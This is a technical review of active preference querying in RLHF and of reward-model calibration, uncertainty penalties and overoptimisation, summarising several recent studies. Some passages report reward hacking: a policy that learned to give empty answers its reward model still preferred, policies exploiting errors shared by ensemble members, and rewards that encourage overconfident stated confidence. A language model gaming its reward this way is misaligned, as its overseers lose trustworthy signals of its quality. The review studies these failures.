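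The ensemble had only ten small heads on a frozen language model, so its uncertainty might not have meant anything. Its log loss on single labels was about the same as an ordinary reward model's, but it did much better when the researchers scored its forecasts for several labels jointly. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and for two similar pairs, one gives the first option a 90% chance of winning in each pair while the other gives it 10%. The ensemble's average forecast is then 50% for each pair, the same as that of a single model that forecasts 50% for each. But the ensemble gives a 41% chance that the first option wins both times, while the single model gives 25%. Joint scoring rewards the ensemble for representing how much one answer would reveal about the other, which active querying needs.

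### Epistemic neural networks

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to training the policy itself, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Its reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $z$ besides the prompt and the answer. Each value of $z$ gives a different plausible reward function. An ordinary ensemble is the simplest case, where $z$ is the index of the ensemble member.

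Their version has 100 members, and each one adds two small networks to a shared estimate:

$$r_z(x,y)=m(h)+p_z(h)+d_z(h)$$

Here $h$ is the language model's embedding of the prompt and answer, and $m$ is the head that gives the ordinary reward estimate. The prior network $p_z$ has fixed random weights, while the differential network $d_z$ learns from the labels.

The prior networks make the members disagree where there are no data. Suppose that for a pair of answers the shared margin is 0, one member's prior network adds 1 to it, and another's subtracts 1. At first these members forecast 73% and 27%. If labels on similar pairs are evenly split, the differential networks learn to cancel the priors, and both forecasts move to 50%. On an unfamiliar kind of pair, the differential networks have not learned to cancel the priors, so the members still disagree.

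Together, these networks add well under 5% to the parameter count. Only training the shared estimate changes the underlying language model. The differential networks train on the language model's embedding without changing the model, which makes an ensemble of 100 members practical.

For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 pairs. The algorithm calculates the variance of the 100 forecasts for each pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to the annotator. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about water in food as positive or negative. The variance was lowest for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and highest for "positive" and "Neutral.", where the annotator's choice would be informative.

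This is essentially the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in a 2024 study. It works better here, plausibly because the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving. In the earlier study, the rule could keep selecting poor answers for labeling because Gemini Nano kept generating them.

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that ordinary offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The annotator was again simulated, this time by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

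### How much of the tenfold gain comes from selection?

The offline baseline and the new method differ in when they train as well as in how they choose pairs. The baseline collects every label on answers from the starting policy, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy. The new method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, so people would always be judging answers like those the policy currently writes.

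Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that picks two of the 16 answers at random. This is the right baseline for active querying because it uses fresh answers without selecting which ones to compare. The researchers report large gains from both online training and selection, but the tenfold figure combines the two. If online training alone had matched the offline result with 40,000 labels, for example, it would account for a factor of five and selection for a factor of two.

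Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this in their online versions by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal used to rate each answer when training the policy. Part of the advantage over offline training may come from this constant.

The paper's abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

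$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

separately for each method, and extended both curves. By this forecast, one million actively chosen labels would match one billion offline ones. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

The forecast also depends heavily on the fitted exponents. $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one for the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

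### Looking for large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests two selection rules that favor pairs of answers likely to differ greatly in quality over closely matched pairs. Its pool of answers is unusually varied because 30 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered every prompt. An ensemble of small heads, using code from *RewardUQ*, estimated a range for each answer's reward. A language model with 235 billion parameters then scored both answers in each selected pair from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average was marked as preferred.

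DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible chance that one answer beats the other:

$$\max_{A,B}\ \sigma\left(\overline r_A-\underline r_B\right)$$

where $\overline r_A$ is the top of A's range and $\underline r_B$ is the bottom of B's. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for every answer from within its range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.

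In the earlier example, answer X has an estimated reward of 2.0 ± 0.3, Y has 1.8 ± 0.8 and Z has 0 ± 2.0. If we add a bad answer W with −3.0 ± 0.2, DeltaUCB compares Y with W, because Y's chance of winning could be as high as 99.7%. Even the lowest plausible chance is 97.8%, so the annotator's choice will almost certainly just confirm the reward model's prediction. InfoMax, in the version described earlier, still compares Y with Z.

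The researchers argue that a label can be worth collecting even when the model can already predict it, because a policy learns from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one. They reason that a pair with a large gap in quality gives a less noisy training signal than two answers of similar quality.

To compare the rules, they trained new reward models and policies on the resulting datasets, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, where the starting model scored 0.290. They trained the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and tested them on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

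| Selection rule | Average gap between the two answers' scores | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The study treats a difference of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, both gap-seeking rules beat random choice, InfoMax fell just short of the threshold, and the two rules that look for the best answer, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, did worse than random. Those two rules found excellent answers but compared them with other excellent answers. For policies, all three established rules did worse than random choice.

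The active rules' advantage for reward models is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, DeltaUCB averaged +0.282 and DRTS +0.277, close to the +0.278 for random choice. DeltaUCB's standard deviation across these runs was only 0.011, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain its +0.339. A difference in settings is more likely, since the researchers tuned the active rules separately for reward models and for policies. Random choice has no settings to tune, so the active rules had more chances to produce a high score.

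The policy results held over five seeds, with DRTS averaging +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either rule beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Much of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, but the gap-seeking rules also scored higher on average across the other three benchmarks.

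It is less clear that the annotator's answers produced this gain. One method in the study needs no annotator. It always pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. This method produced the best policies, with an average gain of 0.137, but the worst reward models, with a gain of 0.100. A reliable contrast between the two answers therefore seems to matter more for training a policy with DPO than information about people's preferences. A reward model trained on the same contrast may mostly learn to recognise the larger model's style.

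The benefit of active querying also depends on the training method. Random pairs did much better with the alternative methods IPO and SimPO than with DPO, though only in large datasets.

### Random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active querying while the policy was learning. It trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers, an annotator compares some of them, and the policy is updated directly on those comparisons. The annotators were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

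The active rule first selects the prompts for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gives a low probability to each answer it writes. From these prompts, it then selects the answer pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which favours pairs whose outcome the policy already predicts with confidence. The rule uses no ensemble, so it can't distinguish a lack of data from a question that has many good answers.

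Random choice had a higher average win rate than active choice in 17 of 27 combinations of policy, task and annotator, most with three runs each. Some of its leads were much larger than the noise. With GPT-5 as the annotator, the 7-billion-parameter policy beat its starting point 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively chosen ones.

Active selection sometimes protected against a collapse in the policy's general abilities. When a weak reward model labelled answers for harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random pairs and 0.4 points with active selection. The 12.4-point average loss reflects a few runs that went badly wrong. But when the same reward model labelled answers to general instructions, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

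Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra computing time is hard to justify. That is clearly right when the annotator is a reward model that answers almost instantly and active selection brings no gain. But if a selection rule did save human labels, three more minutes on one processor could easily cost less than an expert's time.

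### Choosing which prompts to label

A later study gives active querying more support. In the experiments of Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, the algorithm decides which prompts need the annotator at all. The current policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for its favourite. The score is the entropy of the votes:

$$VE=-\sum_j \hat p_j\ln\hat p_j$$

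where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$. If all ten members of an ensemble vote for the same answer, the score is 0. If they split five to five, it is 0.69, and if each votes for a different answer, it is 2.30.

In each batch, the algorithm finds the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones and sends the prompts above it to the annotator. For each of these prompts, the annotator compares the answer that a randomly chosen ensemble member rates highest with the answer whose margin against that one is most uncertain. For each prompt below the threshold, the ensemble labels the pair on which its average prediction is most confident. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the annotator's, because training on its own predictions would reinforce its errors.

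The algorithm also discards pairs for which the members' forecasts are close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%. Removing this filter made little difference.

The most useful experiment replaces the ensemble's vote with a random choice of prompts and keeps everything else the same, including the share of prompts that the annotator sees. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the ensemble gave a higher average win rate than random choice at every number of labels, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, the ensemble would still do better in all three pairs one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

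Over the same number of training rounds, AERO used 43% to 49% as many labels as online DPO and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 for all three policies tested. Some of this saving comes from the ensemble's synthetic labels, which would help even if prompts were chosen at random. AERO also used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA, an earlier method that also combines an ensemble with synthetic labels. AERO scored clearly higher than SEA for one policy (15.3% against 14.2%) and about the same for the other two.

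The annotator in this study is a reward model that always picks the answer with the higher score. Human annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with noisy or human feedback to future work.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Annotator | Candidates | Selection rule | Baseline | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | 16 existing pairs | Ensemble disagreement and two others | Random pairs | Accuracy on held-out human labels | No significant gain |
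| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Noisy simulator | 100 answers from a fixed model | Double Thompson sampling | Two random answers | Best of 100 answers, judged by the simulator | About a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Noisy simulator | 16 answers from the current policy | Highest ensemble variance | Offline training, and online training on random pairs | Policy's win rate, judged by the simulator | A tenth of the labels that offline training needs |
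| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Language model | 30 answers from 30 models | Bandit rules and gap-seeking rules | Random pairs from the same pool | RewardBench 2 and four policy benchmarks | Better policies with gap-seeking rules; unclear for reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Answers from the current policy | High entropy, then largest margin | Random pairs from the same policy | Policy's win rate and general benchmarks | No consistent gain |
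| Singhal and colleagues | Reward model without noise | 20 answers from the current policy | Split votes in an ensemble | Random prompts, same share labelled | Policy's win rate, judged by the same reward model | Gain in all three runs |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against offline training, while Oh and colleagues used a random baseline that was already online. If much of the benefit comes from fresh answers, the online baseline already had that part of it.

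The two studies also tested different ideas. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which an ensemble disagreed. Oh and colleagues looked for pairs with a large margin and did not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so their result is weak evidence against ensembles and better evidence that seeking large margins doesn't help when every answer comes from the same policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the largest model in the pool had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, so large gaps in quality were easy to find.

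Double Thompson sampling performed best in one study and worse than random choice in another, probably largely because the studies measured different outcomes. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 100 answers from the same source as the training answers, so labels on the best candidates were directly useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained a separate reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, where three of the four answers to a typical prompt are wrong. Double Thompson sampling had selected training pairs with average scores of 4.9 and 4.6 out of 5, which teach a model little about recognising bad answers.

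Poor uncertainty estimates could explain the failure in the summary experiments. Gleave and Irving found that the correlation between disagreement and error rose as they added ensemble members, and they speculated that thousands might be enough. Asghari and colleagues used 100, with fixed prior networks to keep the members different from one another. But Dwaracherla and colleagues succeeded with ten, so the number of members can't fully explain the failure. Their algorithm also had thousands of new pairs to choose from for each prompt, instead of 16 old ones.

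Every clear gain from active querying in these experiments came with an artificial annotator, and this is the difference between them that should worry a developer most. Gleave and Irving ran the only one of these experiments with human labels and found no gain. Zhou and Biyik also found none with crowd-sourced labels for robots.

Random noise in people's answers is not enough to explain this. Active querying still worked with the simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues, which gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time, less often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. The uncertainty estimates of Gleave and Irving's ensembles predicted the ensembles' errors poorly even when a reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels.

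But as in the robot experiments, a simulator fits the learner's assumptions unusually well. The simulated preferences also come from a neural network that processes text much as the learner does. People may care about things that the learner's embedding doesn't represent, such as whether a cited fact is true. The ensemble could then be confident about pairs where human labels would correct it. Asghari and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using a simulator much larger than the policy, so that its choices would be hard to imitate.

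Using the annotator as the judge creates another risk, because a policy can learn to exploit the annotator's flaws. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the reward model that had supplied the labels still preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time. An active method that learns an annotator's preferences faster could also learn to exploit its flaws faster, and the win rate measured by that annotator would rise in either case.

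All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and no trained policy had more than nine billion parameters. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might help even less with larger models because such models need less steering, but they note that training could also behave differently at that scale.

A direct test would repeat the online experiment of Asghari and colleagues with human annotators. One policy would learn from random pairs and another from pairs chosen by the ensemble, and different people would then compare the two policies' answers. The comparison would need only about 1,100 judgments for a win rate of 53% to be two standard errors above 50%. Most of the labor would go into the training labels. At five minutes each, 20,000 labels for each policy would take about 3,300 hours in total, and a convincing result would need several runs.

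## Does a calibrated reward model lead to better-trained policies?

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by 3. The answers keep their order, so picking the best of $n$ answers gives the same result. But a margin of 1 becomes 3, which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 95%. If the first forecast was right, the second is badly overconfident, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises.

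The size of the rewards also matters when a policy trains with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The best policy weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so tripling the reward $r$ has the same effect as dividing β, the strength of the penalty, by 3. If the starting policy writes two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5, the best policy writes the better answer 88% of the time. Tripling the rewards raises that to 99.8%.

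This limits what temperature scaling can do for a policy. Dividing all the rewards by 3 has the same effect as tripling β, so an engineer who tries many values of β and keeps the best policy will get the same policy with or without temperature scaling. Some training algorithms remove the effect of the reward scale altogether. GRPO, a common choice for language models, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward. Its original version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 3.

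A single β can't correct errors that differ between prompts. If the margins are accurate for code but twice as large as they should be for poems, the policy will drift on poems as if the penalty there were half as strong.

### How far a policy can safely drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when over-optimisation sets in. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models, then scored the answers that those models favoured. The researchers measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

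$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and γ how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce it. For best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. Larger reward models and more labels raised the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods like direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model.

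Aouad and colleagues derive that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many comparisons allows only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

The simplest reason for the gap between predicted and true reward is that picking high scores also picks lucky errors. Suppose a learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward is then the learned reward times

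$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

If both variances are 1, an answer with a learned reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Halving all the learned rewards would correct the forecasts, but the same answer would still rank highest.

The choice of answer changes only if the noise differs between answers. If true rewards have a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected true reward of 1, while one that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected true reward of 2. Knowing which rewards are uncertain can therefore improve a policy in a way that rescaling all of them can't. But noise of this kind only slows the rise in true reward, so it can't explain why true reward eventually falls.

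### Calibration on old answers and on new ones

A reward model can pass a calibration test and still fail during training, because training makes the answers it overrates more common. Suppose it overrates one formulaic style by 3 points, and 1% of the starting policy's answers have that style. Only about 2% of the test pairs then contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw barely affects the expected calibration error (ECE). If all other rewards are equal and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5, the optimal policy uses the style in 80% of its answers. About a third of the pairs drawn from this policy would contain exactly one such answer and so reveal the flaw.

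Eisenstein and colleagues observed a similar shift when they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. As training went on, their 25 reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged, especially when the drift penalty was weak.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training. Their 1.7-billion-parameter policy solved mathematics problems, and its reward was the estimated probability that its final answer was correct. The true outcome is easy to check with this reward, though it isn't a preference reward. They compared two rewards based on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One used the model's ordinary next-word probabilities, and the other used a version that their own company had trained to give probabilities for a set of options. They calibrated both on answers from other models and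 then left them unchanged.

On 25,600 answers from the policy, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.4% for the company's version and 14.1% for the ordinary probabilities. The policy's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the company's version as the reward and to 75.5% with the ordinary probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so nearly halving the calibration error did not clearly improve accuracy.

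The company's version also ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause. The training setup may also have hidden a benefit. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left the policy little to learn from either reward. And the algorithm compares each answer with its group's average, so an error that lowers every reward in a group equally has no effect.

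Calibration worsened when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The reward model gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The labels used for calibration came from problems of mixed difficulty.

*PEBS* (2026), which corrects reward models for differences in how individual raters use the scale, comes closest to testing calibration alone. The correction doesn't change which answer in a pair scores higher, so any effect on the policy must come from the size of the rewards. In a preregistered experiment with a seven-billion-parameter policy, the uncorrected reward collapsed at a divergence of 1 or more, while the corrected one did not. This suggests that calibration can matter even when pairwise accuracy stays the same. But the correction may have helped mainly by shrinking the rewards, which a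 further control could test by using the uncorrected reward with a stronger drift penalty.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine the scores of five reward models. One takes the lowest score. The other subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean:

$$\tilde r=\bar r-\lambda\,\text{Var}(r_k)$$

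A larger reward model again supplied the true scores in place of people. When ensembles picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, they improved the final true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The cautious rules for combining the five scores showed no over-optimisation, but a plain average did when the labels were noisy.

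In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only with a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues got more mixed results with human preference data. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for general quality, and the chat assistant overused formulaic answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is best for its members' average reward. Averaging cancels the members' independent errors but does not remove a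 bias they share.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a value for λ. If the plausible rewards for an answer are normally distributed, the cautious reward is $\bar r-\text{Var}(r_k)/2\beta$, where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. The derivation imagines an opponent who can lower the rewards but is penalised for doing so. A Bayesian derivation without this opponent adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, so the variance penalty reflects a decision to be cautious as well as the uncertainty.

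For example, suppose four reward models give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance 3.2, so with a β of 1 the cautious reward is 0.6. An answer that all five models score at 1.5 would get a higher cautious reward, although its mean is lower. With a β of 0.1, the formula gives −13.8, far below the lowest score. The exact calculation gives −0.84; the formula differs because these rewards aren't normally distributed.

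With a variance penalty, the scale of the rewards matters even for picking the best of $n$ answers. With the penalty weight λ fixed at 0.1, the disputed answer scores 1.88 and beats the undisputed one, which scores 1.5. Tripling every reward triples the means but multiplies the variance by nine, so the disputed answer scores 3.72 and loses to the undisputed one, which now scores 4.5. The uncertainty estimate also has to be accurate, because if the ensemble's standard deviation is half the true value, the penalty is only a quarter of what was intended.

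*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty that doesn't require an ensemble. The penalty grows as an answer's internal representation moves in directions that the starting policy's answers rarely covered.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A reward model's uncertainty can also help decide when to consult a second model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to compare two answers and estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged the pair instead. This resembles active querying, except that the judge's verdict is used directly to train the policy and doesn't update the reward model.

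On RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, accuracy was 68.0% without the judge and 88.1% when the judge decided every pair. Sending only the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge gave 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so the uncertainty estimate was useful for choosing pairs where the judge could help.

The benefit for trained policies is less certain. On Arena-Hard, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar share chosen at random. But when it decided only about 6% of pairs, also chosen at random, the win rate fell to 26.5%. A stronger judge is unlikely to make training worse, so this drop suggests that differences of one or two points may be noise.

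With a fixed budget of judge calls, the uncertainty estimates don't have to be calibrated as long as they rank the pairs correctly.

### Accuracy alone doesn't make a good teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can improve very slowly even when its reward model ranks every answer correctly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to generate. The training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the rewards for the policy's answers to a prompt, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum time.

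In one experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, a strong reward model supplied the "true" rewards. One version compressed these rewards to a variance of 0.11 without changing their order. The policy improved much more slowly with these perfectly ordered rewards than with a learned reward model that had a variance of 0.63 but correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. With longer training, flawed reward models made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

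After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the squeezed one, so their exact size means little. Variance doesn't affect picking the best of $n$ answers, which depends only on how the reward model ranks them.

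Razin and colleagues first put all the reward models on the same scale, because tripling the rewards multiplies their variance by nine. A small variance can still be correct if people barely care which of the policy's answers they get, but it is a sign of underconfidence if they have clear preferences.

The variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers but similar scores to another's. In tests with publicly available reward models, the best one for training differed from policy to policy, so a single leaderboard can't show which to use for each policy. *PEBS* cites earlier research in which the rank correlation between measures of reward models and the results of training on them was only 0.08 to 0.31.

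### Two other meanings of calibration

In *InfAlign*, an answer's calibrated reward is the share of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that it beats. Any transformation that keeps the rewards in the same order, such as multiplying them all by 3, leaves this share unchanged. The researchers estimated it from 100 answers per prompt, then trained policies for best-of-4 selection using a function that gives extra weight to the top ranks. When a larger reward model was used to judge the answers, these policies had win rates up to 3 percentage points higher than the best competing method for helpfulness, and up to 8 points higher for summaries.

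Using ranks can conflict with calibrated preference forecasts. If the best and worst answers to a prompt differ by only 0.09 in reward, the forecast is nearly even, with a 52% chance that the best answer is preferred. Ranking stretches this gap to the full range from 0 to 1, just as it would if the worst answer were dangerous.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* studies whether a policy's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers added confidence scores to the answers in RewardBench. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, normally scored the worse answer higher in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse answer claimed high confidence and the better one claimed low confidence. Training a policy on such a reward model gives it an incentive to express high confidence.

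One remedy in the study changes the reward during training. It scores the answer without its confidence statement, giving a reward $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of past rewards:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer 1 point above average gains 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence, while an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8 for the same claim. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of an eight-billion-parameter policy's stated confidence from 25.7% to 15.5%, and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.4%. On general conversation, the policy scored slightly lower than with ordinary training.

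*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the policy's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). This penalty encourages the policy to state confidence too close to 0 or 1. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, would fix this. Both versions require knowing which answers are correct.

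### Checking a reward model before relying on it

A reward model that is accurate and well calibrated on a fixed benchmark may not stay so once the policy changes. A better check is to pause training at several points and ask people to compare new answers from the current policy. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the reward model's accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 75% to 65%. The Brier score on the same pairs would show whether the model's predicted probabilities are still better than always predicting 50%.

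Some of these comparisons should be between the current policy's answers and the starting policy's. If the predicted reward keeps rising while people choose the new answers less often than they did at the previous checkpoint, over-optimisation has begun. Splitting the results by length and type of prompt also helps, because one drift penalty can't correct errors that differ between groups. The spread of rewards among the policy's answers to each prompt shows how much the policy can still learn from them.

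The final test is to train policies and have people, or at least a model unrelated to the reward model, judge the results. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, training on random rewards gave 72.8% accuracy and training on the answer key gave 76.9%, so a better reward could raise accuracy by about four points. To isolate the effect of calibration, an engineer would train one policy on the original rewards and one on corrected rewards that keep the order of the answers to each prompt, tune β separately for each, and repeat both runs several times. A correction that differs from prompt to prompt would be more informative than temperature scaling, because tuning β can reproduce the effect of temperature scaling.
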